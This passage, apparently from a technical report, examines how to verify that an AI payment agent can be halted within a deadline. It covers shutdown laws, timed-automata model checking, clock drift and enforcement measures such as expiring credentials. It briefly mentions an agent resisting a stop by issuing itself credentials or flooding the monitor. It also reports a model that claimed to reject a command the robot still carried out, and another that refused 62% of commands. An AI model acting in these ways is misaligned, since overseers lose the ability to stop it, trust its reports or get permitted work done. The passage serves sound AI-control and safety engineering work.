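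Other laws and proposals are similarly vague about stopping AI systems. Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez examined contain a binding requirement to stop. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down "promptly". One California law does set a deadline, giving AI providers 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard comes closer to what an overseer needs by requiring developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off its features, and how long each measure takes to reach every endpoint.

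### Fixed limits or general duties

The main argument for a numerical bound is that it makes clear whether someone has met it. A company that takes ten minutes to stop an agent can argue that its response was "prompt", but not that it met a two-minute limit. A number can also go into a formula, a test or a contract. Regulators can set such limits, as the trading rules do by requiring firms' monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event.

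According to a recital to the corresponding rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, alerts should come as close to instantly as is technically possible, "and therefore within no more than five seconds". This reasoning is a weakness of the example because it starts from what the technology could do, not from how much harm an algorithm can do in five seconds. The payment agent makes at most three payments in that time, but a fast trading program can send thousands of orders. The rules also give no number for the next step, requiring only that firms take remedial action "as soon as possible" after the alert.

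A single time limit for all AI systems would suit few of them. If the limit were two minutes, an agent that pays one bill an hour would make at most one more payment before it stopped, while one that pays five a second could make 600. A legal limit could also encourage companies to measure the delay from whichever event suits them, or to cut the power when an orderly shutdown would do less damage.

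Regulators could avoid most of these problems by requiring each system to be halted before it can cause more than a tolerable amount of harm, instead of setting a fixed time limit. Each operator would have to state how much harm is tolerable, show how quickly its system could cause that much, and demonstrate a shorter time from onset to halt. Process safety already works this way. The operator would have to repeat the calculation whenever the agent became faster. However, operators would choose their own tolerable harm, and a company may set it too high when other people bear the losses, so the regulator should set the figure for serious harms.

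### Human or automatic stops

Speed is the strongest argument for automatic stops, because nobody can meet the 4 s limit in the payment example. People may also get worse at catching an AI system's rare failures as it becomes more accurate, because they trust it more. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to evidence that people who trust an automated system more are less likely to notice its failures.

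Automatic stops also act on false alarms, which is the main argument against them. The payment monitor polls 8,640 times a day, so if one poll in a thousand wrongly reports misbehaviour, the agent stops about nine times a day. A person might see at once that an unusual burst of payments is the monthly payroll. Automatic stops also let anyone who can trigger the alarm halt the company's payments.

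How much this matters depends on what the automatic stop does. If it suspends the credentials and a person restores them within 90 s, nine false alarms take up at most about 13 minutes a day. If each one leads to a full shutdown and ten minutes of tidying up, they take up an hour and a half. The automatic stop should therefore be as easy to reverse as possible.

It should also follow a simple rule, because a language model in that role can block too many commands or too few. Bajrami and colleagues tested a larger local model in simulation, and it broke no safety rules, but only because it refused 62% of commands. In one session, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command to move at 50% speed near a person, while the robot moved at that speed.

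People are better suited to deciding whether the agent may resume. That decision needs context and someone accountable for it, and it can wait a minute or two because the agent is already suspended. The trading rules divide the work this way. So did the PAUSE Act, a Californian bill on companion chatbots that Perez describes, which did not become law. After a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation.

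## What each clock adds to the cost of verification

A model checker's workload depends on the number of clocks, the constants they are compared with, and the number of components that run in parallel.

### Regions

Alur and Dill's classes of clock values are called regions. Suppose m is 3.4 and h is 7.2. As time passes, m reaches 4 before h reaches 8. The same happens from m = 3.9 and h = 7.1. Since guards and invariants compare clocks only with whole numbers, the model can take the same actions in the same order from both points. Every TCTL formula has the same truth value at both, so they share a region. From m = 3.4 and h = 7.6, h reaches its next whole number first. That could enable a different edge, so this point belongs to another region.

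If a model has n clocks, and c is the largest constant for each clock, Alur and Dill's upper bound on the number of regions per location is

n! · 2ⁿ · ∏(2c + 2).

The factors have the following meaning:

- Each clock has 2c + 2 possible ranges: the c + 1 whole numbers from 0 to c, the c gaps between them, and everything above c.
- The fractional parts of the clocks can come in n! different orders.
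- The factor 2ⁿ allows for ties between fractional parts, and for fractional parts of zero.

Suppose each of the five delays in the intervention chain has its own clock, with largest constants of 10, 5, 90, 5 and 8 seconds. The bound is 120 × 32 × 22 × 12 × 182 × 12 × 18, or about 4.0 × 10¹⁰ regions. If the modeller writes the same delays in milliseconds, the bound rises to 2.2 × 10²⁵. The UPPAAL model from earlier shares one clock between the poll and the alarm and adds another for the agent's 2 s interval, which gives a bound of about 2.0 × 10¹⁰.

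Adding a clock with largest constant c multiplies the bound by 4n(c + 1), where n is the number of clocks, including the new one. The observer's clock z, which the query compares with 118, is the sixth clock, so it multiplies the bound by 4 × 6 × 119 = 2,856. The formula clock in AF≤118 multiplies the bound by the same factor.

A modeller can often use fewer clocks. The steps of the chain follow one another, so a single clock can time them all if each step resets it. Adding the agent's clock and the observer's makes three, which lowers the bound from 5.7 × 10¹³ to 1.2 × 10⁷.

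### What the complexity results mean

TCTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the formula, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other solvable with polynomial memory, so a fast method for all models is very unlikely. If the model contains unknown constants instead of numbers, even reachability becomes undecidable, as described earlier.

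*Model Checking Timed Automata with One or Two Clocks*, by Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, examines how much of this difficulty remains when a model has only one or two clocks. The table combines the paper's results with earlier ones it cites.

| Clocks in the automaton | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One | Can it reach a given location? | As easy as in a graph without clocks |
| One | TCTL with upper and lower bounds only | Polynomial time |
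| One | TCTL with "exactly c" bounds as well | PSPACE-complete |
| Two | CTL with no time bounds at all | PSPACE-complete |
| Three | Can it reach a given location? | PSPACE-complete |

Reachability is PSPACE-complete even when every constant is 0 or 1, if the number of clocks is unlimited.

The payment example can be one of the easy cases in the table. The payment requests do not affect the intervention chain, so the modeller can leave them out and describe everything from normal operation to the halt with one automaton that has seven locations and a single clock x. Both shutdown formulas, with EF≤t and AF≤t, use only upper bounds.

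For EF≤t, the polynomial algorithm calculates the shortest time to a halt as a function of x. In Deciding, this time is 21 − x until x reaches 20, and 1 s after that. While the agent is misbehaving and the monitor has yet to poll, the shortest time is 31 − x. The largest value is 31, so the possibility formula holds for every t ≥ 31, as before. The algorithm applies only to one-clock automata, on which region and zone methods can still take exponential time.

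Clocks are unnecessary if each step has a range of whole-number durations. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2006), in *Efficient timed model checking for discrete-time systems*, study graphs in which each arrow is labelled with a range such as [20, 90]. Checking these graphs against TCTL formulas with upper and lower time bounds takes polynomial time. The choice of time unit has little effect, because switching from seconds to milliseconds adds only about ten binary digits to each number.

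However, such a graph has no clock to record how long ago the monitor polled. If the wait for the next poll is modeled as an arrow with the interval [0, 10], the longest time from onset to halt is still 118 s, but the threshold for the possibility formula incorrectly drops from 31 s to 21 s.

### Zones and difference bound matrices

Tools avoid listing regions one by one. They work with zones, each of which can cover thousands of regions.

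While the person is deciding, the clock h shows the time since the alarm, m the time since the poll, and z the time since onset. The alarm came 0 to 5 s after the poll, so m − h is between 0 and 5. The poll came 0 to 10 s after onset, so z − m is between 0 and 10. The invariant adds the constraint h ≤ 90.

A difference bound matrix (DBM) stores these facts in a square table with one row and one column for each clock and for the constant 0. Each entry is the upper limit on the row's clock minus the column's clock.

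| | 0 | h | m | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **h** | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **m** | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **z** | 105 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

The tool derives the 105 in the bottom row, which the modeller never entered, by treating clocks as points and upper limits as distances between them. The shortest route from z to 0 goes through m and h, with length 10 + 5 + 90. This is the same sum that gave 105 s as the longest time from onset to the stop command.

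To check whether z can exceed 105 in this location, the tool adds the condition z > 105. This condition contradicts the upper limit of 105, so the zone is empty and no run reaches it. Such contradictions always appear as a round trip with a negative total length.

Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-based verification of timed automata*, give the costs of the operations for n clocks:

- Resetting one clock takes time proportional to n, because the tool only copies entries.
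- Letting time pass also takes time proportional to n. The tool deletes the upper limits on single clocks and leaves the differences alone, since all clocks advance together.
- Adding one clock condition, such as the guard h ≥ 20, takes time proportional to n². In the example, it also raises the lower limits on m and z to 20.
- Checking whether one zone lies inside another takes time proportional to n².
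- Recomputing all the shortest routes takes time proportional to n³.

These computing requirements are modest for six clocks. Most of the running time goes into comparing each new zone with all the zones already stored for the same location.

### Keeping the number of zones down

A forward search can produce new zones forever. While the agent behaves normally, the monitor resets m every 10 s and nothing resets h. After k polls, h is exactly 10k greater than m, so every poll leads to a new zone.

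Extrapolation stops this by discarding detail that cannot matter. The model never compares h with a number above 90, so the tool replaces any larger limit with "more than 90", and all the zones from the tenth poll on are the same. A tool can also ignore a clock wherever the model will reset it before testing it again, as it does with h until the alarm. This automatically achieves much of what a modeller does by reusing clocks.

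Extrapolation enlarges zones, which could make unreachable locations look reachable. Tools used it for years before Bouyer published the first complete proof of its correctness in 2003. The proof covers models that compare clocks only with constants. If guards may also compare two clocks with each other, as in x − y < 2, extrapolation can fail. Bouyer and colleagues present a four-clock automaton for which every extrapolation to a finite set of zones gives a wrong answer. An error of this kind causes a false alarm if the falsely reachable location represents a missed deadline, but if it represents a successful halt, the engineer may conclude that a broken stop button works.

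The newer simulation approach leaves zones unchanged and discards a new zone if everything possible from it is also possible from a stored zone. Suppose the person has been deciding for 60 s in one state and 30 s in another, and every other clock has the same value in both. The person may issue the stop in either state but has more time left in the 30 s state. Anything reachable from the 60 s state is therefore also reachable from the 30 s state, so the tool can skip the 60 s state.

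This comparison treats lower limits such as h ≥ 20 separately from upper limits such as h ≤ 90. Herbreteau, Srivathsan and Walukiewicz (2011), in *Better Abstractions for Timed Automata*, proved that no correct method using only these limits can discard more. Their test takes time proportional to n², no more than an ordinary check of whether one zone contains another. Later versions also handle comparisons between clocks, though the test can then take exponential time. UPPAAL uses extrapolation, while the open-source tool TChecker uses simulation.

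With either technique, Bouyer and colleagues usually find only a few zones per combination of locations and variable values. The main obstacle is now the number of these combinations. The payment model has seven reachable combinations of locations, but a model of a company with ten such agents, each with its own monitor and overseer, would have 7¹⁰, or about 280 million.

Model checkers for untimed systems reduce the number of states they check by exploring only one order of independent actions. This is harder with clocks, because resetting x and then y leaves a different zone from resetting y and then x. Bouyer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that model checkers could not handle very large networks of timed components. For models with few clocks and many discrete states, they recommend tools such as nuXmv, which uses logical formulas to represent many discrete states at once.

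### Why liveness costs more than reachability

The observer query checks whether a bad state is reachable, one where the observer is still waiting after 118 s. The leads-to query `bad --> Payment.Halted` checks liveness, because it fails if some run goes on forever without a halt. Liveness is harder to check because the tool can no longer discard a zone merely for lying inside another.

Suppose the stop service may resend a failed command, at least 1 s after the last attempt and at most 60 s after the first. Let y measure the time since the first attempt. Just after the first retry, y is between 1 and 60. Just after the second, it is between 2 and 60, so the second zone lies inside the first. For reachability, the tool can drop the smaller zone because any state reachable from it is also reachable from the larger one. But if a liveness check replaces the smaller zone with the larger, the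 graph contains a loop in which the service retries forever, even though real runs allow at most 60 retries.

To avoid such false loops, tools merge two zones only if they are equal, or if each can do everything the other can. Far fewer zones qualify, so the search has to explore many more of them. In theory, too, liveness is harder than reachability. A reachability question takes polynomial time to answer if the tool is given a reachability graph whose zones have already been merged freely, but a liveness question is still PSPACE-complete given the same graph.

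*TEMPORA* (2025) includes an algorithm that checks both directions of the comparison at once instead of running the one-way test twice.

### A machine in milliseconds beside a person in minutes

A person takes a minute or two to respond to an alarm, while a software agent may act every few milliseconds. UPPAAL's shortest counterexample for the 117 s deadline had 63 actions, 58 of them payment requests. An agent that acts every 5 ms can start 22,001 actions in the 110 s before revocation.

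If a modeller converts every constant from seconds to milliseconds, the numbers in each zone's matrix become a thousand times larger, but the number of zones stays the same, while the number of regions grows. Verification with zones takes more computation when some components run much faster than others. *Exact Acceleration of Real-Time Model Checking* (Hendriks and Larsen, 2002) describes how a program that polls its surroundings many times between changes breaks the search into needless fragments.

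*Exact acceleration of complex real-time model checking based on overlapping cycle* shows the fragments in a small example. A control program repeats a loop that takes 3 to 7 time units, while a clock y tracks the slower surroundings. On successive visits to one location, y ranges from 3 to 7, then 6 to 14, then 9 to 21, then 12 to 28. These ranges overlap and together cover every time from 3 onward, but the tool stores each one as a new zone and continues until y reaches the threshold at which something else happens.

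In acceleration, the modeller can add a shortcut that lets any amount of time pass in one step. Hendriks and Larsen add a detour through two more copies of the loop, with a location between them where the program may wait indefinitely. They prove that this does not change which states are reachable if three times the loop's shortest duration is at most twice its longest. Later versions need only one extra location, which the program can enter once the ranges overlap.

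The table gives UPPAAL's running times for a larger model with several loops, with and without the latest version of the shortcut.

| Threshold for the slow clock | Without shortcut | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.032 s | 0.002 s |
| 10⁵ | 0.256 s | 0.002 s |
| 10⁶ | 1.7 s | 0.002 s |
| 10⁷ | 12 s | 0.003 s |
| 10⁸ | 120 s | 0.002 s |
| 10⁹ | 1,191 s | 0.002 s |

The loops in this model take between 6 and 24 time units. An agent that acts every 5 ms completes 18,000 loops in 90 s, which corresponds to a threshold between 10⁵ and 10⁶. A single fast agent beside a slow person would therefore add only a second or two to the time needed to check a model of this size. Fragments become a serious problem when they multiply with the states of other components. In a model of a security gateway for connected devices, the shortcut reduced the checking time from 71 s to about 1 s.

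The proofs cover only reachability, and only loops that have a single clock and vary somewhat in duration. The payment agent acts exactly every 2 s, so its ranges never overlap. If the modeller allowed 1.9 to 2.1 s instead, the ranges would cover every moment from 19 s onwards. But a shortcut skips the individual payments, so it cannot help with a query that counts them.

If a model compares clocks using only ≤, ≥ and =, a tool can treat time as whole numbers, advancing all clocks one unit at a time, and still correctly determine which locations are reachable. This is simple, and sometimes faster than using zones. *Time-Darts* (Jørgensen, Larsen and Srba, 2012) describes an automaton with n loops, in which loop i resets its own clock every i time units. For n = 6, a plain Python program using whole-number steps took 5.5 s, while UPPAAL, which uses zones, took 27.5 s.

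But the number of steps grows with the constants. Jørgensen and colleagues cite tests by Lamport in which zones became faster once the largest constant exceeded about 10. Lahtinen's discrete-time model of the Falcon safety system had the same problem, because the controller ran so many times while a breaker opened.

A time-dart reduces the storage. It records a starting point and two distances along the line that the clocks follow as time passes, which mark the points still to explore and those already explored. In tests on a protocol that keeps processes from using a resource at the same time, the plain method handled constants up to 18 before running out of memory, and time-darts reached 66 within the five-minute limit. On other models, time-darts allowed one to five more tasks, trains or other components. The payment model's constant is larger than 66 even in seconds, at 90, and far larger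 in milliseconds, at 90,000.

**Coarser units.** Whole-number methods benefit directly from a larger time unit. The modeller should round upper limits up and lower limits down, so that the rounded model still allows every real delay. Suppose the measured maximum delays are 10, 4.3, 90, 4.3 and 7.6 s. They total 116.2 s, or 118 s when each is rounded up to a whole second, so rounding uses up 1.8 s of the deadline.

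Rounding outwards to whole seconds does not work for the agent's own pace, because 5 ms becomes 0 to 1 s, which allows infinitely many actions in no time. If the agent's actions cannot affect the chain, it is better to check the two time scales separately. UPPAAL can establish that revocation comes within 110 s in a model without payments, and dividing 110 s by the agent's interval then gives the number of actions. If the agent can delay the stop by flooding the monitor, this calculation is invalid and both time scales must be in the same model.

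### Removing variables from a voting model

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that reduces the number of discrete states by removing variables. The program first estimates which values a variable could have at each location, erring towards too many. It then replaces each affected edge with one copy for every possible value. It leaves the clocks and their conditions unchanged. Because the program works on the automata themselves, it never has to build the full state space.

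The test case is a simplified Estonian election with voters, an election authority and a coercer. Voters can vote by post from time 1 to 7, online from 6 to 9, or on paper from 10 to 11. One property is that a voter ordered by the coercer to abstain can escape punishment only by abstaining. The table gives UPPAAL's results for four voters and three candidates when nobody can vote twice.

| Removed from the model | Symbolic states | Memory | Time |
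|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 million | 7,113 MiB | 369 s |
| Vote tally and turnout | 79 million | 7,113 MiB | 369 s |
| Also each voter's chosen voting method | 1.3 million | 122 MiB | 6 s |
| Also the vote and punishment records of all voters but one | 0.4 million | 45 MiB | 5 s |

With 32 GB of memory, UPPAAL could check the full model for up to four voters and the smallest version for up to seven. If voters could change their votes, the limits were three and six. The smallest version uses much less memory and time, but it allows only three more voters because each added voter multiplies the number of states.

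Removing the tally and turnout saved nothing, probably because the remaining variables already determine them. Kim and colleagues found no easy way to choose the variables automatically and recommend asking someone who knows the system.

In the payment model, the counter n is a good candidate for removal when the query concerns only time, because it has 14 possible values and the deadline does not depend on any of them. The variable `bad` is a poor candidate because it is true exactly when the agent is in Misbehaving, so removing it merges no states. The monitor's polls would also no longer depend on whether the agent was misbehaving, so they could miss misbehaviour forever and the 118 s query would fail.

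A tool can also start with too little detail and add more as needed. Roussanaly, Sankur and Markey (2019), in *Abstraction Refinement Algorithms for Timed Automata*, let the tool describe zones with only a few clock comparisons at first. If it finds a run that violates the property, it checks whether the full model allows that run. If not, it adds comparisons that would have ruled the run out. They consider this more useful than removing whole clocks, since a well-designed model usually needs all its clocks and the tool ends up putting them back.

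### What to leave out, and in which direction the error goes

A simplification can add runs that the original model does not have, remove runs that it does have, or do both. Deleting a guard or an upper time limit adds runs. Deleting an edge or fixing a delay at a single value removes them. Which of these is safe depends on the property:

- For a claim about every run, such as "halted within 118 s", adding runs is safe. If the claim holds for the larger set, it holds for the original.
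- For a claim that some run from the initial state reaches a halt, removing runs is safe. If a run remains that halts, the original has it too.
- For the claim that a halt remains possible from every reachable state, neither is safe in general. An added run can offer a quick halt that the real system lacks, and a removed run can hide the state in which the person is stuck.

Kim and colleagues' method adds runs but never removes any, and they prove it correct for formulas that use A but not E. It can therefore support the inevitability deadline but not AG(misbehaving → EF≤t halted).

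The table shows how some changes to the payment model affect the two thresholds. An error that raises a threshold is on the safe side.

| Simplification | Inevitable from (correct: 118 s) | Possible from (correct: 31 s) |
|---|---|---|
| One clock times all the steps in turn | 118 s | 31 s |
| The model leaves out payment requests | 118 s | 31 s |
| The monitor may poll at any time up to 10 s after the last poll | 118 s | 21 s, too low |
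| The person always takes exactly 90 s | 118 s | 101 s |
| The person always takes exactly 20 s | 48 s, too low | 31 s |
| The person has no upper time limit | never | 31 s |

Fixing the response at 90 s gives the right deadline because, in this model, a slower person always means a later halt. That would no longer be true if a login expired after 60 s, since someone who responded at 50 s would succeed but someone who responded at 90 s would not. Fixing the response at 20 s would not reveal the expiry, because the person would always respond before it.

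For nested formulas, the safest simplifications produce a model that is timed bisimilar to the original, meaning that each model can match every step of the other with the same delays. Timed bisimulation preserves all TCTL formulas. Checking it automatically can take exponential time, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete. *Witnesses and Counterexamples for Timed Bisimulation* (2026) also notes that ordinary zone graphs, though sufficient for reachability, lose information that this check needs. For a small change, such as reusing a clock, a written argument is usually easier.

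These rules assume that time can always advance in both models and that all clocks run at the same rate. The first assumption needs checking after each change, because deleting an edge but keeping its time limit can create a timelock. Leaving out a way the AI could resist, such as issuing itself new credentials, removes exactly the runs on which the deadline fails.

If a claim about every run fails after a simplification that adds runs, the engineer should replay the counterexample on the full model, which takes much less computation than searching all the runs. If the full model allows the counterexample, the claim fails there too. If not, the simplification left out something that matters, and the last step the full model can follow shows where.

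## Inexact clocks, uncertain delays and the running system

In a timed automaton, all clocks advance at exactly the same rate, testing a guard takes no time, and no delay exceeds its limit. But the computers that run the payment agent and its stop service have clocks that gain or lose time and programs that detect an event only when they next check for it, and a cloud service that has always responded within 5 seconds may one day take 5 minutes.

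### How a tiny clock error adds up

A cheap quartz clock can be wrong by about 50 parts per million. If every clock in the intervention chain runs slow by that much, the 118 s take about 6 ms longer, and an observer whose own clock runs fast by the same amount records about 118.012 s. The query with `z <= 118` is then false. Any such drift, however small, would make it false, because the slowest run already takes the full 118 s.

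Swaminathan, Fränzle and Katoen give a smaller example of this in *The Surprising Robustness of (Closed) Timed Automata against Clock-Drift*. Two clocks x and y start together and return to 0 whenever x reaches 2. With perfect clocks y never exceeds 2, but with the slightest drift it can. In the payment system, a little slack is enough to keep the query `A[] (Observer.Waiting imply z < 119)` true as long as every clock's rate is within about 0.4% of the correct one.

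Drift is more dangerous in a loop, where errors can accumulate. Suppose the agent and an automatic checker take turns. The agent may pay no sooner than 2 s after its previous payment, and the checker may check a payment no later than 2 s after its previous check. At the start, the agent has just paid and the last check was 1 s ago, so the first check comes within 1 s. The next payment comes at least 2 s after the first, and so at least 1 s after the first check, which again leaves the checker at most 1 s. With perfect clocks, no payment waits more than 1 s for its check.

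If each time limit can be wrong by 1 ms, the checker can be 1 ms late and the agent 1 ms early in every round.

| Round | Payment | Check | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 1.001 s | 1.001 s |
| 2 | 1.999 s | 3.002 s | 1.003 s |
| 3 | 3.998 s | 5.003 s | 1.005 s |
| 500 | 997.501 s | 999.500 s | 1.999 s |

The wait has doubled after about 17 minutes. With an error of a microsecond, doubling would take about twelve days, but any error, however small, would eventually double the wait.

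*Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, by De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, uses a two-clock automaton with these timing rules to explain a 1998 result by Puri. If the bad state is a wait of 2 s, the automaton never reaches it with perfect clocks but can reach it with any clock drift. If the bad state is a wait of 3 s, the automaton cannot reach it for any error below a third of a time unit. An ordinary model checker reports both bad states as unreachable, so its answer doesn't distinguish the fragile design from the sound one.

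Such errors need many rounds to build up. Swaminathan and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps, the standard analysis in UPPAAL is also correct if the drift is small enough. The model and the bad state must use only ≤ and ≥, so the bad state can be defined as z ≥ 119 but not as z > 118. The tolerable drift may shrink as the number of steps grows. If the clocks resynchronise regularly, as in many communication protocols, the standard answer holds without a limit on the number of steps.

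A designer can also prevent an error in one round from carrying over to the next by having the checker start its clock at each payment instead of at its previous check.

### What robust model checking proves

A robust check succeeds only if the system avoids the bad states for some positive amount of clock drift and of error in the guards. De Wulf and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether this holds when every loop in the region graph resets every clock. The payment model does not meet that condition, because the agent's loop leaves the clocks h, s and p running while they are idle. Resetting them in that loop meets the condition and changes nothing else.

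Puri's algorithm explores regions as usual, but when it touches a region that lies on a loop, it adds the whole region, because small errors can eventually move the clocks from any point in it to any other. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so in theory it is no harder than ordinary reachability. The published proof needed repairs. Puri had claimed that two zones that share no point are always at least 1/2 apart, but De Wulf and colleagues show that with n clocks the distance can be as small as 1/n.

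They consider the algorithm unusable in practice because it has to build the regions. Kordy, Langerak and Polderman (2010), in *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability*, describe a prototype based on UPPAAL that works with zones instead. They tried it on the sound and video synchronisation protocol mentioned earlier, in which video may run at most 15 ms ahead of the sound or 150 ms behind it. At best, their method is as fast as an ordinary depth-first search.

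A successful robust check shows that some margin exists, but the margin could be as small as a microsecond. Sankur (2015) gives a procedure, which may not terminate, for computing how much guard error a design can tolerate. For a shutdown, choosing the margin first is often simpler. The modeller can add 0.1 s to each of the five limits in the chain and run ordinary UPPAAL, which should then confirm a bound of 118.5 s.

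In *Robust Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Timed Automata*, Bouyer, Markey and Reynier extend robust checking to linear-time properties such as "a halt always follows". Their results do not cover the requirement that a halt always remains possible, because it is not a linear-time property.

### Programs that react almost at once

A stop service is a program that repeats a cycle of reading its clock, testing which actions are due and performing one. In the model, it receives the stop command the instant the person sends it, but in reality it may be in the middle of a cycle at that moment.

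In *Almost ASAP Semantics*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin replace "as soon as possible" with "within Δ of the moment it becomes due". The designer still writes the model as if the controller reacted instantly, and the tool computes the largest Δ for which the system remains safe. In their example, a message arrives when the environment's clock reaches 1, and the environment enters a bad state unless the controller acknowledges the message before a timeout. If the timeout is 1, the controller passes the ordinary check only because it answers in no time, which no hardware can do. A timeout of 2 gives the controller time to react, so a real program can implement it.

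If a controller is safe for one value of Δ, it is safe for every smaller value, so a faster computer cannot break the guarantee. Any controller that is safe for some positive Δ will work on hardware that is fast enough. Without clock drift, Δ must exceed three times the longest program cycle plus four times the interval between clock ticks. For a stop service with a 50 ms cycle and a 10 ms tick, Δ must exceed 190 ms. If the largest safe Δ is 150 ms, the company could shorten the cycle to 30 ms, which lowers the bound to 130 ms.

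A model without Zeno runs may still be impossible to implement. De Wulf and colleagues mention automata that force actions at times 0, ½, 1, 1¼, 2, 2⅛, 3, 3¹⁄₁₆ and so on. Time advances without limit, but the gap after each whole number is half as long as the gap after the previous one, so eventually no computer can act fast enough. A model with a positive Δ rules this out.

In practice, modellers can keep using familiar tools. In *Systematic Implementation of Real-Time Models*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin express the same semantics in ordinary timed automata, check the automata with UPPAAL or HyTech, and generate program code from the verified model.

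### Clocks on separate machines

The monitor, the stop service and the payment system probably run on different machines. *Distributed Timed Automata with Independently Evolving Clocks* (Akshay, Bollig and colleagues, 2013) studies networks in which each component's clocks run at their own rate, which may change over time. A component can read other components' clocks but reset only its own.

Akshay and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide whether any choice of clock rates leads to a forbidden sequence of events. No algorithm can decide whether some sequence of events remains possible under every choice of rates, even if the rates may differ only within fixed limits. An engineer could therefore check that payments never follow a revocation at any clock rates, but has no general method for checking that a sequence leading to a halt remains possible at all of them. Akshay and colleagues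 offer a computable substitute that may miss some of the sequences possible under every choice of rates but never includes a wrong one.

These results concern the order of events, not their duration. If clock rates have no limits, a 5 s timer on one machine could last an hour by another machine's clock. A deadline in seconds across several machines always depends on an assumption about how far their clocks can diverge.

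When one component reads another's clock, the model also leaves out the communication this requires, as Balaguer and Chatain (2013) point out in *Avoiding Shared Clocks in Networks of Timed Automata*. In the version of the payment example where the stop service acts by itself 90 s after the alarm, a modeller might give the service the guard h ≥ 90, but h belongs to the person's automaton. Balaguer and Chatain give a criterion for when two automata can behave the same without the shared clock, if they may copy clock values whenever they synchronise. The payment example is easy to repair by having the monitor send the alarm to the stop service as well, which then starts its own clock.

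Separate clocks can distort measurements too. If the payment system's clock is 3 s behind the monitor's, a shutdown that took 120 s appears in the logs as 117 s and seems to have met the deadline.

### Clocks that can pause

Some time limits should count only part of the elapsed time. A company may want to limit how long the person spends on an alarm, excluding a phone call in between, or limit an agent's total active time. The natural way to measure such times is with a stopwatch, a clock that the model can pause and resume without losing its value.

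*The Impressive Power of Stopwatches* (Cassez and Larsen, 2000) shows that adding stopwatches to timed automata gives them the full power of linear hybrid automata, which model quantities that rise and fall at constant rates. An example is the water level in a tank, which rises at 1 cm per second while a pump fills the tank and falls at 2 cm per second while it drains. A single stopwatch is enough to make reachability undecidable.

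The reason is that a paused stopwatch can store a number of any size. The difference between two stopwatches can represent a counter. The automaton adds 1 by running the first stopwatch for exactly one time unit while the second is paused, and subtracts 1 by doing the reverse. It tests for zero by checking whether the two are equal. With two such counters, the automaton can imitate the two-counter machines described earlier, and no algorithm can decide whether those stop. An ordinary clock cannot store a number this way because it keeps advancing until it is reset.

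UPPAAL accepts stopwatches but approximates their behavior by adding runs that the model doesn't have. If it confirms that every run meets a deadline, that result is reliable. DTU's *Stopwatches in UPPAAL* warns that the search may never finish and that the tool may fail to verify properties that hold.

The modeller can often avoid stopwatches. If the person spends at most 90 s on an alarm and interruptions add at most 60 s, an ordinary clock with a limit of 150 s covers every case. The deadline then rises from 118 s to 178 s.

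### A measured maximum is not a limit

The model allows 5 s for revocation. Suppose the stop service depends on a shared cloud service, and the slowest of 10,000 revocations timed by the company took 5 s. Even if the trials were independent, the true rate of slower revocations could be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and the trials don't show how slow those would be. The company may also have run them at quiet times, whereas a misbehaving agent could be flooding the same service with requests.

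Ordinary software can create long delays without any fault. In the robot experiments described earlier, Bajrami and colleagues had their program retry up to ten times when a provider temporarily refused a request, with growing waits of at most 60 s. If a stop service did this with waits that started at 1 s and doubled each time, the nine waits would total 243 s. With up to 5 s for each attempt, revocation could take 293 s and a halt could come 406 s after onset, though the average over a month would hardly change.

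UPPAAL has proved that the system halts within 113 + R seconds of onset if revocation takes at most R seconds. The 118 s bound assumes R = 5. The formula is still useful when R is uncertain. For example, a company that can tolerate 150 s needs evidence that R ≤ 37.

*Unknown Biases and Timing Constraints in Timed Automata* (Haase and Katoen, 2024) treats both time limits and failure probabilities as unknowns. One can then ask, for instance, how often a connection may lose messages if at least 90% of transfers are to succeed in time. If each time limit is used only as an upper bound or only as a lower bound, the best limits are known in advance under mild restrictions, and existing methods can handle the probabilities.

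A backup that shares a service with the original adds very little. If two stop services are each late once in a thousand times, and their delays are independent, both will be late together once in a million times. But if outages of a shared cloud service cause most of the delays, both may be late together almost once in a thousand times.

### Enforcing the limits

A company that cannot prove that the cloud service answers within 5 s can limit the effect of a slow answer, for example by issuing credentials that expire after 30 s unless the stop service renews them. After a stop command, the stop service no longer renews them, so the payment system starts refusing the agent's requests within 30 s, even if the revocation message never arrives.

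Another way is to use a timeout with a fallback. If the payment system has not confirmed the revocation after 5 s, a local device blocks the agent's network connection to that system. Blocking takes at most 3 s. The table compares these arrangements.

| How access ends | Onset to last effect, at most | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One revocation request | 118 s | the cloud service answers within 5 s |
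| Up to ten requests with growing waits | 406 s | the tenth request succeeds |
| Credentials that expire after 30 s | 143 s | the payment system enforces the expiry |
| Timeout and network block | 121 s | the local device works, and the agent has no other route |

The expiring credentials give a longer deadline than the single request, but that deadline depends on a machine that the company may control and can test. The drawback is that if the stop service breaks down, legitimate payments halt within 30 s. The payment system should measure the 30 s with a timer that only moves forward. If it compares the expiry time with the calendar clock and someone sets that clock back by a minute, the credentials last a minute longer.

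For machines, the equivalent is a timer that cuts the power unless it keeps receiving a signal, provided a sudden loss of power is safe. Bajrami and colleagues apply the same principle to a sensor without safety certification by making the robot stop when its camera disconnects.

### Watching and testing the running system

A runtime monitor compares events in the real system with the limits in the model. It could start a timer at each alarm and report if the system has not halted after 103 s. More usefully, it could time each step separately. A revocation that takes 7 s shows that the condition behind the 118 s is false, even if the person responded quickly enough for the system to meet the deadline.

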